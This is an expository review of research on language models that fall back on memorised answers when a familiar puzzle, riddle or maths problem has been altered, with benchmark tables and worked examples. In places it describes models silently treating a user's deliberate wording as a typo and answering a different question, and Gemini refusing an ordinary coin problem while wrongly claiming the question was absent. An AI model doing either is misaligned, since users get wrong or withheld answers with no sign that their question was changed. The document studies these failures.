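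Size by itself doesn't predict whether a model will follow a changed convention. A bigger model associates "Absence makes the heart grow" more strongly with "fonder", but it is also better at using the rest of the prompt. Which of these grows faster seems to depend on the task and on how clearly the prompt signals the change. The prompts in the swapped-label tests held 16 examples of each label, while Memo Trap gives one short instruction to change the ending of a saying that every large model has memorised.

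### Adding in base 9

A choice between two options shows which answer a model picks, but not whether it could carry out the unusual task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested that ability with 11 tasks in which the usual conditions no longer hold, such as two-digit addition in bases other than 10.

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and a 1 in the second place from the right stands for nine. Adding the last digits, 7 + 2, gives nine, which is written 10, so the answer ends in 0 and 1 carries over. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also adds up to nine, so the full answer is 100. Converting to base 10 gives the same result, since 27 becomes 25, 62 becomes 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written 100 in base 9.

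A model that answers 89 may not know what base 9 is. To check for this, Wu and colleagues paired each task with a much simpler one that also depends on the changed rule. For arithmetic, the model had to name the whole number that comes after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, and a model that answers 19 hasn't grasped the rule.

These are GPT-4's results, in per cent:

| Base | Addition, direct answer | Addition, step by step | Addition, step by step, with 16 solved examples | Next-number check |
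|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 passed the base-9 comprehension check nine times out of ten but got fewer than one in four additions right when it answered directly. The check is less useful for the other models. The version of Claude that Wu and colleagues tested got only 0.2% of base-9 additions right, but it also failed more than half of the checks, so it may not have understood the rule.

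Wu and colleagues conceded that unusual bases are harder in some ways, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. But difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the model had probably seen more of them in training.

GPT-4's low accuracy in base 9 could mean that it was adding in base 10, or that it was trying to add in base 9 and making mistakes. Counting how often it gave the base-10 answer would help to separate the two, though both probably played a part. The solved examples raised accuracy to 88.4%, so GPT-4 could do most of these sums with enough guidance. But examples demonstrate the method as well as clarifying the task. With four-digit numbers and no examples, accuracy fell to 14.6% in base 9 while staying at 83.4% in base 10, which looks more like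 unreliable base-9 addition than a misread prompt.

In another of their tasks, GPT-4 had to write a program that draws an object upside down, and to include a straight line at the top of the picture. The line checked whether it had understood the instruction, since flipping the picture would put the line at the bottom. For vertical flips, the line was right 99% of the time, but the objects were often wrong. For objects with a usual way up, such as a house, human judges accepted 89.5% of the normal drawings and 44.9% of the flipped ones. For objects that look the same either way, they accepted 72.1% of the normal drawings and 68.6% of the flipped ones.

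Most of the loss therefore came from orientation rather than from an inability to draw. In one published example, GPT-4 flipped the line as instructed but did not flip the house, which nearly always appears upright. This resembles the reasoning model that used the Fibonacci sequence even after noting that the rabbits were infertile.

### Common tasks and likely answers

Arithmetic in base 9 is rare in text, and so are its answers. McCoy and colleagues separated the effect of a rare task from the effect of a rare answer in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

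"Embers of Autoregression" compares common tasks with rare ones that a simple procedure could solve equally well. Multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 is common online because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no special use. For the number 328, GPT-4 got the first right (622.4) but the second wrong, giving 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also translated sentences into ordinary Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant with 23%.

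If GPT-4 had mistaken the task for a temperature conversion, it would have answered 622.4. Its actual answer, 457.6, is close to 328 × 7/5 = 459.2, so it seems to have attempted the right calculation and made an error. A single answer can't settle this, but it shows that a drop in accuracy on a rare task doesn't have to mean that the model did the common task instead.

The probability of the answer matters separately. When the task was to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. The task was the same in both cases, so GPT-4 can't have confused it with another. McCoy and colleagues explained this with Bayes' rule, which they applied to answers rather than tasks:

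P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

When the input fully determines the answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, and the second should make no difference. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so some wrong answers get a value above zero. Suppose that, by the model's estimate, the correct decoding of a secret message fits the letters 20 times better than some other sentence, but the other sentence is 100 times more common. The model then favors the wrong sentence by 5 to 1.

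GPT-4 made a typical mistake when it had to decode a message by moving each letter back 12 places in the alphabet, a much rarer cipher than the one that moves them 13. The correct decoding was that something was not exactly planned from the beginning. GPT-4 answered that we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet, which is fluent but has little to do with the letters.

The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

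The effect of the answer's probability was more persistent. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning before unlikely answers. For some rare tasks, it used far more tokens than for the common version, with almost the same accuracy.

### How newer models do

Models have since overcome some of these failures. GPT-4 scored close to 100% on two other tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, one on a form of logical deduction and one on simple algebra with repetitive examples, and o1 handled the easier rare tasks in 2024. Current reasoning models can almost certainly add two-digit numbers in base 9 too, since GPT-4 got most of these sums right when given solved examples, and newer models write out the carries without examples. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have published a rerun of Wu and colleagues'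 test on 2026 models.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the Prize tasks, varying how long the models reasoned rather than their size. Accuracy rarely fell with longer reasoning, so the researchers built new tasks where it did. In one, the user has an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits that is, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning.

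A variant of the fruit question imitated the wording of famous paradoxes. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distracting text. They suggested the text helped by making the paradox harder to recognise.

Smaller models still have trouble with openly changed rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) took two models trained with reinforcement learning and tested them on problems whose rules contradict known facts. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on these, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Based on the models' written reasoning, the paper attributes the drop to their reciting what they had memorised.

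Larger models of the same period struggled when an instruction changed only the form of the answer. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra step, such as writing the correct answer backwards or adding one to it if it was a number. GPT-4o got 81% right when it only had to name the letter of the correct option, and about 29 points less on average with the extra steps. Spelling a word backwards is hard for a model that works in tokens, so habit doesn't explain the whole drop. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collected 1,012 prompts whose instructions go against the conventions of fine-tuning data. Some of the 15 models it covers rank lower on these prompts than on ordinary instructions.

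How the user states the new rule can matter as much as the model's size. *Code over Words* (2026) changed the rules of a game and measured how much models still relied on the words' usual meanings, with lower scores for greater reliance. With the rules in ordinary language, Llama-3-70B scored −0.18 and relied on the old meanings more than the 8-billion-parameter version did. With the same rules written as code, the 70B model scored +0.29. The larger model could evidently apply the new rules once the familiar words were removed, much as Flan-PaLM could learn "foo" and "bar".

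A model that accepts a redefinition may not keep to it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, using 870 ordered pairs of words. If "letter" should mean "mouse", a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray could end in "letter". The instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word from 18% to 2%.

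The researchers then put another sentence between the redefinition and the test. When that sentence used "mouse" in the ordinary way, as in a mouse eating crumbs, the model went back to preferring "mouse". The same sentence had almost no effect without the redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky concluded that the model weighs an instruction against later evidence of how the user uses words, rather than applying it as a fixed rule.

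It is debatable whether this is a failure. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid using the word "mouse" for a mouse, and a person who saw the extra sentence might also decide that the ordinary word was still in use. The experiment tested only one model, of moderate size and released in 2024, but it shows that one ordinary sentence can undo an explicit redefinition without contradicting it.

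## Riddles with the trick removed

In the tests with swapped labels and redefined words, models were told about the change or shown examples of it. A modified riddle comes with no such warning, and it looks like the famous version except for a changed number or weekday.

Hobbyists noticed before most academics that models fail on altered riddles. *Misguided Attention* (2024), a public collection of altered riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments, suggests that models mistake the prompt for the unmodified problem because that problem is so common in their training data. The hidden-task formula gives much the same explanation. One of the prompts is a trolley problem in which the five people on the main track are already dead.

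Larger studies have since compared models on the original riddles and the altered versions. The altered versions are often far easier, so a model whose only problem was weak reasoning should do better on them.

### Making a puzzle trivial

Malek and colleagues built their Unpuzzles dataset from 97 puzzles that are common on the internet. They edited each one by hand, changing as little text as possible, until the answer was obvious. In the chameleon puzzle, raising the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15 makes the proof about remainders unnecessary, because the purple chameleons can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and leave all 47 animals maroon.

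Another puzzle has 100 closed lockers and 100 people. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third opens every third one if it is closed and closes it if it is open, and so on. The ten lockers whose numbers are perfect squares end up open. In the modified version, only the first two people take a turn, so 50 lockers stay open. Google's Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

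Malek and colleagues checked all the answers by hand. They also read the solutions from eight of the ten models and counted those that contained assumptions or steps wrongly carried over from the original puzzle. They left out o3 and DeepSeek R1, which often gave only a final answer.

| Model | Original puzzles (% right) | Modified puzzles (% right) | Gap in points | Modified-puzzle solutions with carried-over material (of 97) |
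|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 | – |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 | 80 |

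(The paper's text gives smaller gaps, from 9.1 to 54 points, which don't match its own table.)

The gaps are real, but these scores don't show how often a random edit would fool a model. The instructions told writers to check that large models still gave the old solution or the old answer after an edit, and to try again if they didn't. So every edit that followed the instructions had already fooled at least one model.

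### What the wrong answers contain

Depending on the model, 73% to 91% of errors contained something from the original puzzle, based on the last column of the table and the number of wrong answers. In 14 to 40 cases per model, the wrong answer was almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. The difficulty of the new puzzle alone would not explain this kind of error.

One of the puzzles describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and asks which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The first is more probable, because two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The modified version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement. OpenAI's o1 chose the bank teller. It repeated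 the two options from the "classic form" and explained why the combined one can't be more probable, although the modified question had no combined option.

Another puzzle describes ducks in a line, with two ahead of a duck, two behind a duck and one in the middle. The answer is three ducks. The modified version has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks, but o1 answered three and said the chicken was really one of the three ducks.

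A model can also reach the right answer by reasoning about the original puzzle. For the 15, 15 and 17 chameleons, o1 correctly answered that they could all become the same colour, but it used the method of the original proof. It calculated a remainder that never changes, found that this didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the chameleons could reach one. That doesn't follow, because an outcome this test doesn't rule out may still be impossible. o1 never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off and all turn maroon.

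Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same route and answered no. It miscalculated the remainder of 47 divided by 3 as 1 instead of 2, which produced the contradiction that the original proof needs. Of GPT-4o's 19 correct answers to modified puzzles, 13 contained carried-over material, so even its low score overstates its performance.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) report similar errors in *PHANTOM RECALL*. In a well-known puzzle, an ant at each corner of a triangle chooses a direction at random. There are eight equally likely combinations, and the ants avoid a collision only in the two where they all go the same way, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the modified version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

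One response stated that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is easier to defend than calling the Tower of Hanoi disclaimer a typo, because "randomly" makes little sense next to a fixed direction. The wording doesn't excuse the answer to another riddle, in which a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual version, the lions haven't eaten for three years and are dead. The model's answer was still the lions, on the grounds that after three days they would be dead or too weak to hurt him.

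### Is the familiar wording to blame?

The context-shifted versions exist to answer this. Malek and colleagues made them for the 64 modified puzzles with a simple answer, such as a number, by having a language model retell each one in a new setting. These are the percentages of correct answers on that subset:

| Model | Original | Modified | Context-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
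| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |

All nine models did better once the familiar wording was gone, by about 11 points on average. The gain for o3 was 5 points, or about three puzzles, and o3 already had no trouble with the modified versions in this subset.

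This comparison favours the retold versions, because the researchers kept an edit only if it still fooled a model and kept a retelling only if the model that wrote it could then solve it. That selection could produce some improvement in every model even if the wording made no difference. I doubt it accounts for the whole effect, given how much of the original puzzles turned up in the solutions, but 11 points is probably too high an estimate of how much the wording lowers scores.

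The retold versions were supposed to be trivial, but o1 still got 41% of them wrong. Some of these errors could come from a lack of ability or a muddled retelling. The new wording may also not fully hide the puzzle, since football fans who convert in pairs behave exactly like the chameleons.

A study of probability puzzles provides some evidence for this last explanation. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) disguised several famous paradoxes and found that the stronger models sometimes named the source anyway. Disguising the paradoxes lowered scores by more than 20% on average. They kept the original mathematics, so a model that recognised the paradox could reuse the right solution, whereas in Unpuzzles the remembered solution is wrong. Recognition helps with the disguised paradoxes and hurts on Unpuzzles, as one would expect if models rely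 on memory in both.

One of their problems, based on the Monty Hall problem, reversed the answer as well. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't have the car. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times in three.

In the altered version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep that belongs to a billionaire. The host can't tell the two sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, at random if there are two, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep. There are three equally likely starting points:

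- The contestant picked the billionaire's sheep. The host has to show the ordinary one, so this case keeps its full probability of 1/3.
- The contestant picked the ordinary sheep. The host would have had to show the billionaire's, which didn't happen, so the probability is 0.
- The contestant picked the car. The host shows the ordinary sheep half the time, which leaves 1/6.

The chance that the contestant already has the right door is 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so staying is now better. Avena and colleagues report that several models recommended switching. This question is harder than the ones about chameleons and ducks, and a person who knows the Monty Hall problem could easily make the same mistake.

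### Changing the answer without removing the difficulty

The Phantom Recall benchmark has more of these in-between cases. The researchers wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, changing constraints or numbers so that the answer would be different. Some variants are trivial. In one, a man must measure out four litres using several jugs, one of which already holds exactly four litres. Other variants still need a trick.

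Models were close to perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, three people judged every answer from six commercial models. The researchers arranged these models in pairs, which they called "thinking" and "non-thinking":

| Models compared | Scores on the variants | Variants only the first solved | Variants only the second solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 59.7% and 29.5% | 48 | 3 |
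| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% and 48.3% | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.4% and 46.3% | 37 | 25 |

The first model did better in every pair, but these pairs can't isolate the effect of thinking because they compare different models. For example, o3 is newer than GPT-4o, and OpenAI trained it differently. If thinking only helped, the second model should rarely solve a puzzle that the first one missed, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 25 times (last column). Some of that is probably chance.

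The scoring was also strict. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting any of its fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. Judges had to mark an answer wrong if it gave a different explanation, even a plausible one, or if they were unsure. So o3's score of 59.7% doesn't mean that it gave the famous solution in the other 40% of cases.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a better prompt. They instructed the model to read the puzzle twice, work through it step by step and check that the answer fitted the question. They also prohibited several things, including using memorised solutions and assuming a "standard" interpretation that the puzzle doesn't state. On five small open models, accuracy rose by between 4.7 points (LLaMA, from 30.9% to 35.6%) and 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8% to 36.9%).

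Those gains amount to 7 and 15 extra puzzles out of 149. The best of the five, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, still got more than 40% wrong. The researchers refined the prompt by trying it on benchmark problems and adding a rule for each failure they found, so it may help less on new puzzles. A ban on memorised solutions can also work only if the model treats its answer as a memorised solution, and in most of these errors there is no sign that it does.

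### The same riddles for people and models

None of this establishes that the modified puzzles are fair. A question that looks like a riddle and ends with "How is this possible?" strongly suggests that there is a trick, and a helpful model might supply one. The best way to check whether the puzzles are fair is to give the same questions to people, as Fascendini and colleagues did.

The 30 modified riddles come from the internet, with a few words changed in each so that a literal answer is correct. One riddle asks what to call a fly without wings, and the answer is "a walk". The modified version asks about a fly with wings, which is just a fly. In another, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the modified version only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

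Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, in separate conversations, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Thinking mode was off. A language model marked the 5,400 responses. A person independently marked 240 of them and mostly agreed with the model's marks. At Princeton, 100 adults each answered three original and three modified riddles on paper, with no time limit.

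Models did worse on the modified riddles than on the originals, averaging 50.7% compared with 84.9%, while people did better, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5%. When the models got a modified riddle wrong, they had used a trick or an unusual interpretation 90.8% of the time. People used one in 11.6% of all their answers to the modified riddles. They read the same wording as the models, so the wording doesn't make a trick answer unavoidable.

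Another problem with the objection is that only nine of the 30 pairs include a question about how something is possible. Many of the rest end with "What am I?" or a plain question, such as how many bananas you can eat if your stomach is completely full.

The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but they found that some modified riddles also have a valid unusual answer, and their main results count those as correct. In the modified cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. A model could answer that Sunday was the horse and Monday the day and still get full marks, even though the riddle no longer needs a horse to explain it. The 50.7% figure may therefore overstate how often the models answered the question as it stood. The stricter scoring leads to the same conclusions.

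The human comparison also has limits. Each participant saw a mixture of real and modified riddles, so someone who had just answered a plain question had a reason to expect another, whereas the models saw each riddle in isolation. More importantly, the participants mostly didn't know the riddles, and the researchers excluded the eight answers where they did. The study therefore can't show whether people who know the cowboy riddle by heart would notice the change to Monday, and those people would be a closer comparison to the models.

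### Knowing a riddle by heart

In the recitation test, models had to complete each original riddle from its first 40%. A shorter opening often didn't identify the riddle, and a longer one left little to complete except a stock phrase such as "How is that possible?". The last column below is the share of riddles each model completed almost exactly.

| | Original riddles (% right) | Modified riddles (% right) | Recited almost exactly (%) |
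|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |

Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the originals. For individual riddles, closer recitation was associated with higher accuracy on the originals (odds ratio 1.43 per standard deviation of recitation) and lower accuracy on their modified twins (0.76).

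An odds ratio of 0.76 is a modest effect. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a modified riddle, a one-standard-deviation increase in how closely it recites the original lowers that chance to about 43%. If it has an 85% chance of solving an original riddle, the same increase raises that chance to about 89%. So memorisation predicts errors, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The table shows that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same share of riddles and were the two best models on the originals. On the modified riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models by almost 30 points, and Opus was the worst. Opus used a trick in roughly three quarters of its answers to the modified riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever did. Knowing the famous version evidently doesn't prevent a model from noticing the change. In terms of the hidden-task formula, both models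 probably start with high odds on the famous riddle, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gives far more weight to the detail that rules it out. The study doesn't show why the two models differ.

Qwen3.5 recited only one riddle almost exactly but still lost 23 points. It closely paraphrased many others, so perhaps a model needs to remember only the idea of a riddle to fall back on the original answer.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that this behaviour is statistically sensible, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle has a trick and answering as if there is one will usually be right. They reply that the label makes no difference, because the models still fail to check whether this particular question needs a trick. I think the defence fairly explains where the expectation comes from, but the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for people show that it doesn't excuse keeping the expectation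 after reading that the cowboy left on Monday.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on riddles like these might reduce the problem, and they recommend testing whether any improvement carries over to other kinds of question. The AmbiBench experiment gives some reason for optimism, since a few hundred ambiguous prompts were enough to make GPT-3 better at identifying the intended task.

### Thinking mode and newer models

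Because thinking mode was off, the riddle results may not apply to how many people now use these models. The Unpuzzles scores suggest that reasoning helps, since the four models that got more than half of the modified puzzles right (o1, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are all reasoning models. But those models also differ from the others in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain their higher scores. The Phantom Recall pairs have the same problem.

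Avena and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing eight models with and without written reasoning. They used 20 probability problems chosen to mislead intuition, most of them new or disguised, and 50 ordinary textbook exercises. Average accuracy was 96% on the exercises and 59% on the misleading problems, where ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest, at 84%. Reasoning made little difference on the exercises but helped considerably on the misleading problems, for every model except Mistral Large 3. So reasoning seems to help most where a model's first answer is likely to be wrong, though only some of the misleading problems are modified versions of famous ones.

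Nobody seems to have published a test of modified riddles on the models of autumn 2026, and the nearest results are about related abilities. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested without written reasoning, did much better than earlier models on every puzzle task in the set. Scores with thinking off have therefore probably risen since June. However, being good at puzzles is not enough to do well on modified riddles, as Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the original riddles and the worst on the modified ones.

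The other recent test, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, asks easy questions several times each. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer in several attempts was enough. When every attempt had to be correct, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on just over 92% of the groups of questions. These aren't modified riddles, but the result matters for anyone trying such riddles on a current model. One correct answer about the cowboy would show that the model can read the question properly, but finding out how often it misreads the question would take many more attempts.

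## Mathematics and physics problems with one condition changed

Models misread ordinary school exercises, as well as riddles, when someone changes a condition. Reading a trick into a riddle is more understandable, because readers expect one there but not in a school exercise.

### Two cars that never meet

Two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same moment and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The distance between them shrinks by 130 km every hour, so they meet after 300 ÷ 130 hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes. If they drive away from each other instead, they never meet, but models still calculate a meeting time.

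*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes this pair in RoR-Bench, a test written in Chinese. Seventeen people collected simple problems, mostly from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle collections, and edited each one so that it looked almost the same but needed a completely different solution. Changing only a number, such as a speed from 30 to 60 km/h, didn't count, because models handle new numbers well. The test has 158 pairs of text problems, about half of them mathematics, and 57 pairs about images.

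Each model answered every text problem five times, and GPT-4o compared the answers with the reference answers. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Modified | Modified, with an instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
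| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 27.9 |

Across all the models, scores averaged 52 points lower on the modified problems than on the originals. Part of that drop arises because Yan and colleagues looked for original problems that strong models already solved. They also didn't count how often wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem, so the scores alone can't be used to distinguish task misidentification from other errors.

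In one problem with published responses, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours in a 3 km/h current. It covers 18 × 8 = 144 km, and the return trip at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the modified version, the boat drifts downstream for those 8 hours, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours because it still added the boat's own speed to the current's.

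o1 made the same mistake when the boat was "floating" instead of "drifting", but it noticed the change when the problem used both words. This is only a handful of conversations, but it fits the hidden-task formula, in which a second clue can tip the balance after the first has failed to.

The worst results came from 32 text problems that have no solution, such as finding the one ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. No model got more than 15% of these right. o1 scored 13.8% (22 of 160 responses) and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.1% (5 of 160). Almost every exercise in a model's training data has a solution, so it is usually reasonable to assume that one exists, but a single phrase in these problems makes that assumption wrong.

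GPT-4.5's score on the unsolvable problems rose from 13.1% to 58.1% when the prompt included another unsolvable problem with its answer and an instruction to read literally, so it evidently had the ability to recognise many of them as unsolvable. With the same help, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 11.3%. Yan and colleagues didn't report whether the example also made models reject solvable problems. If it did, the gain would be less useful.

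GPT-4.5 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original image problems, most of which show famous optical illusions, but worse on the modified ones. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91.2% to 17.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 63.2% to 38.2%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that OpenAI's stronger models were much more likely to name the illusion. Naming it brings up the textbook explanation, which helps only when the question is unchanged.

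### Is the model correcting a typing error?

These models may have interpreted the cars' directions correctly but treated them as a mistake by the user. Calculating how many hours the cars will take to meet makes little sense if they are driving apart, so someone who sends this problem to a chatbot may well have copied it wrongly.

Suppose 80 of every 100 people who send this version meant to write "towards each other". A model that always calculates the meeting time gives those 80 what they wanted, while one that only says "never" helps the other 20. Correcting the user is therefore generally sensible.

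But the model can answer both versions of the question. It could say that cars driving apart never meet, and add that they would meet after about 2 hours and 18 minutes if the user meant "towards each other". That response works for all 100 people. A silent correction gives the 20 who meant what they wrote a wrong answer, and no sign that the model changed their question. A silent correction is also hard to justify once the user has said that the wording is deliberate.

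Yan and colleagues tested whether models were mainly correcting supposed typing errors. Before each problem, they added two sentences guaranteeing that it was correct and telling the model to follow its literal meaning. Scores on the modified problems rose by about 5 points on average and remained 47 points below scores on the original problems, whereas most of the gap should have closed if correction were the main cause. o1 and GPT-4.5 gained about 11 points each, so correction may explain some of their errors.

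The instruction, which was meant to stop the model from misreading questions, also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. One of these problems describes a game with coins and ends with the question of whether the game is fair. Given the instruction, Gemini refused to answer because the problem didn't define fairness, and wrongly added that the problem didn't include that question.

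Ambiguous wording doesn't fully explain these errors. When Yan and colleagues translated the car problem into English, cars approaching each other could also be described as travelling "in opposite directions", an ambiguity raised in GPT-4.5's output. The Chinese phrase, which literally means travelling back to back, is unambiguous. o1 also failed a longer English version they wrote, in which the car in the eastern city drives east and the car in the western city drives west. This wording could be a user's mistake only if both directions were wrong.

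The same tendency affected the marking. Yan and colleagues had to tell GPT-4o firmly not to question the reference answers, because it otherwise disputed the modified problem even when given the correct answer.

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in their models' reasoning. In one, which they saw often enough to name "input distrust", the model treated a condition as a mistake, as when it took "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typo. In another, the model kept reinterpreting a clear statement. In the third, it took only some of the conditions into account.

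The ReasoningTrap test has 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems. For the mathematics, a language model proposed five changes to each of 220 problems from AIME (a US competition for secondary school students) and the hardest level of the MATH500 benchmark. A stronger model and a human expert then kept 84 of the 1,100 results.

Jang and colleagues also tried telling a model, Qwen3-32B, that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions. They tested three versions of this hint:

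| Problems | Original | Modified, no hint | Modified, with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 72.8% | 29.6% | 36.0% to 42.7% |
| MATH500 | 85.5% | 30.6% | 32.0% to 40.5% |

In two tests, with different languages and different models, ruling out a typing error closed only a small part of the gap.

Neither test can show whether the models treated the changed condition as a typo, because both tests work only if the model accepts the sentence that rules one out. A model that treats a statement about the Tower of Hanoi as a mistake can treat a guarantee the same way. The tests do show that users can't reliably prevent the error by saying that they meant what they wrote.

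### Turning the question around

In the car problem, the question stays the same and a condition changes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, changed what the question asks for. Their method works as follows, with an invented problem as the example:

1. Take a problem and its answer. A baker sells 6 cakes at 4 euros each and takes 24 euros.
2. Hide one of the numbers, here the 6.
3. Add the original answer as a known fact, and ask for the hidden number.
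4. Have a language model rewrite the result naturally: a baker took 24 euros by selling cakes at 4 euros each, so how many did she sell?
5. Have a language model solve the new problem, and keep it only if the answer is the hidden number and the text doesn't give it away.

The answer to the new problem is known in advance, so nobody has to solve it by hand. A program can count how often models give the original answer, 24, which is now wrong.

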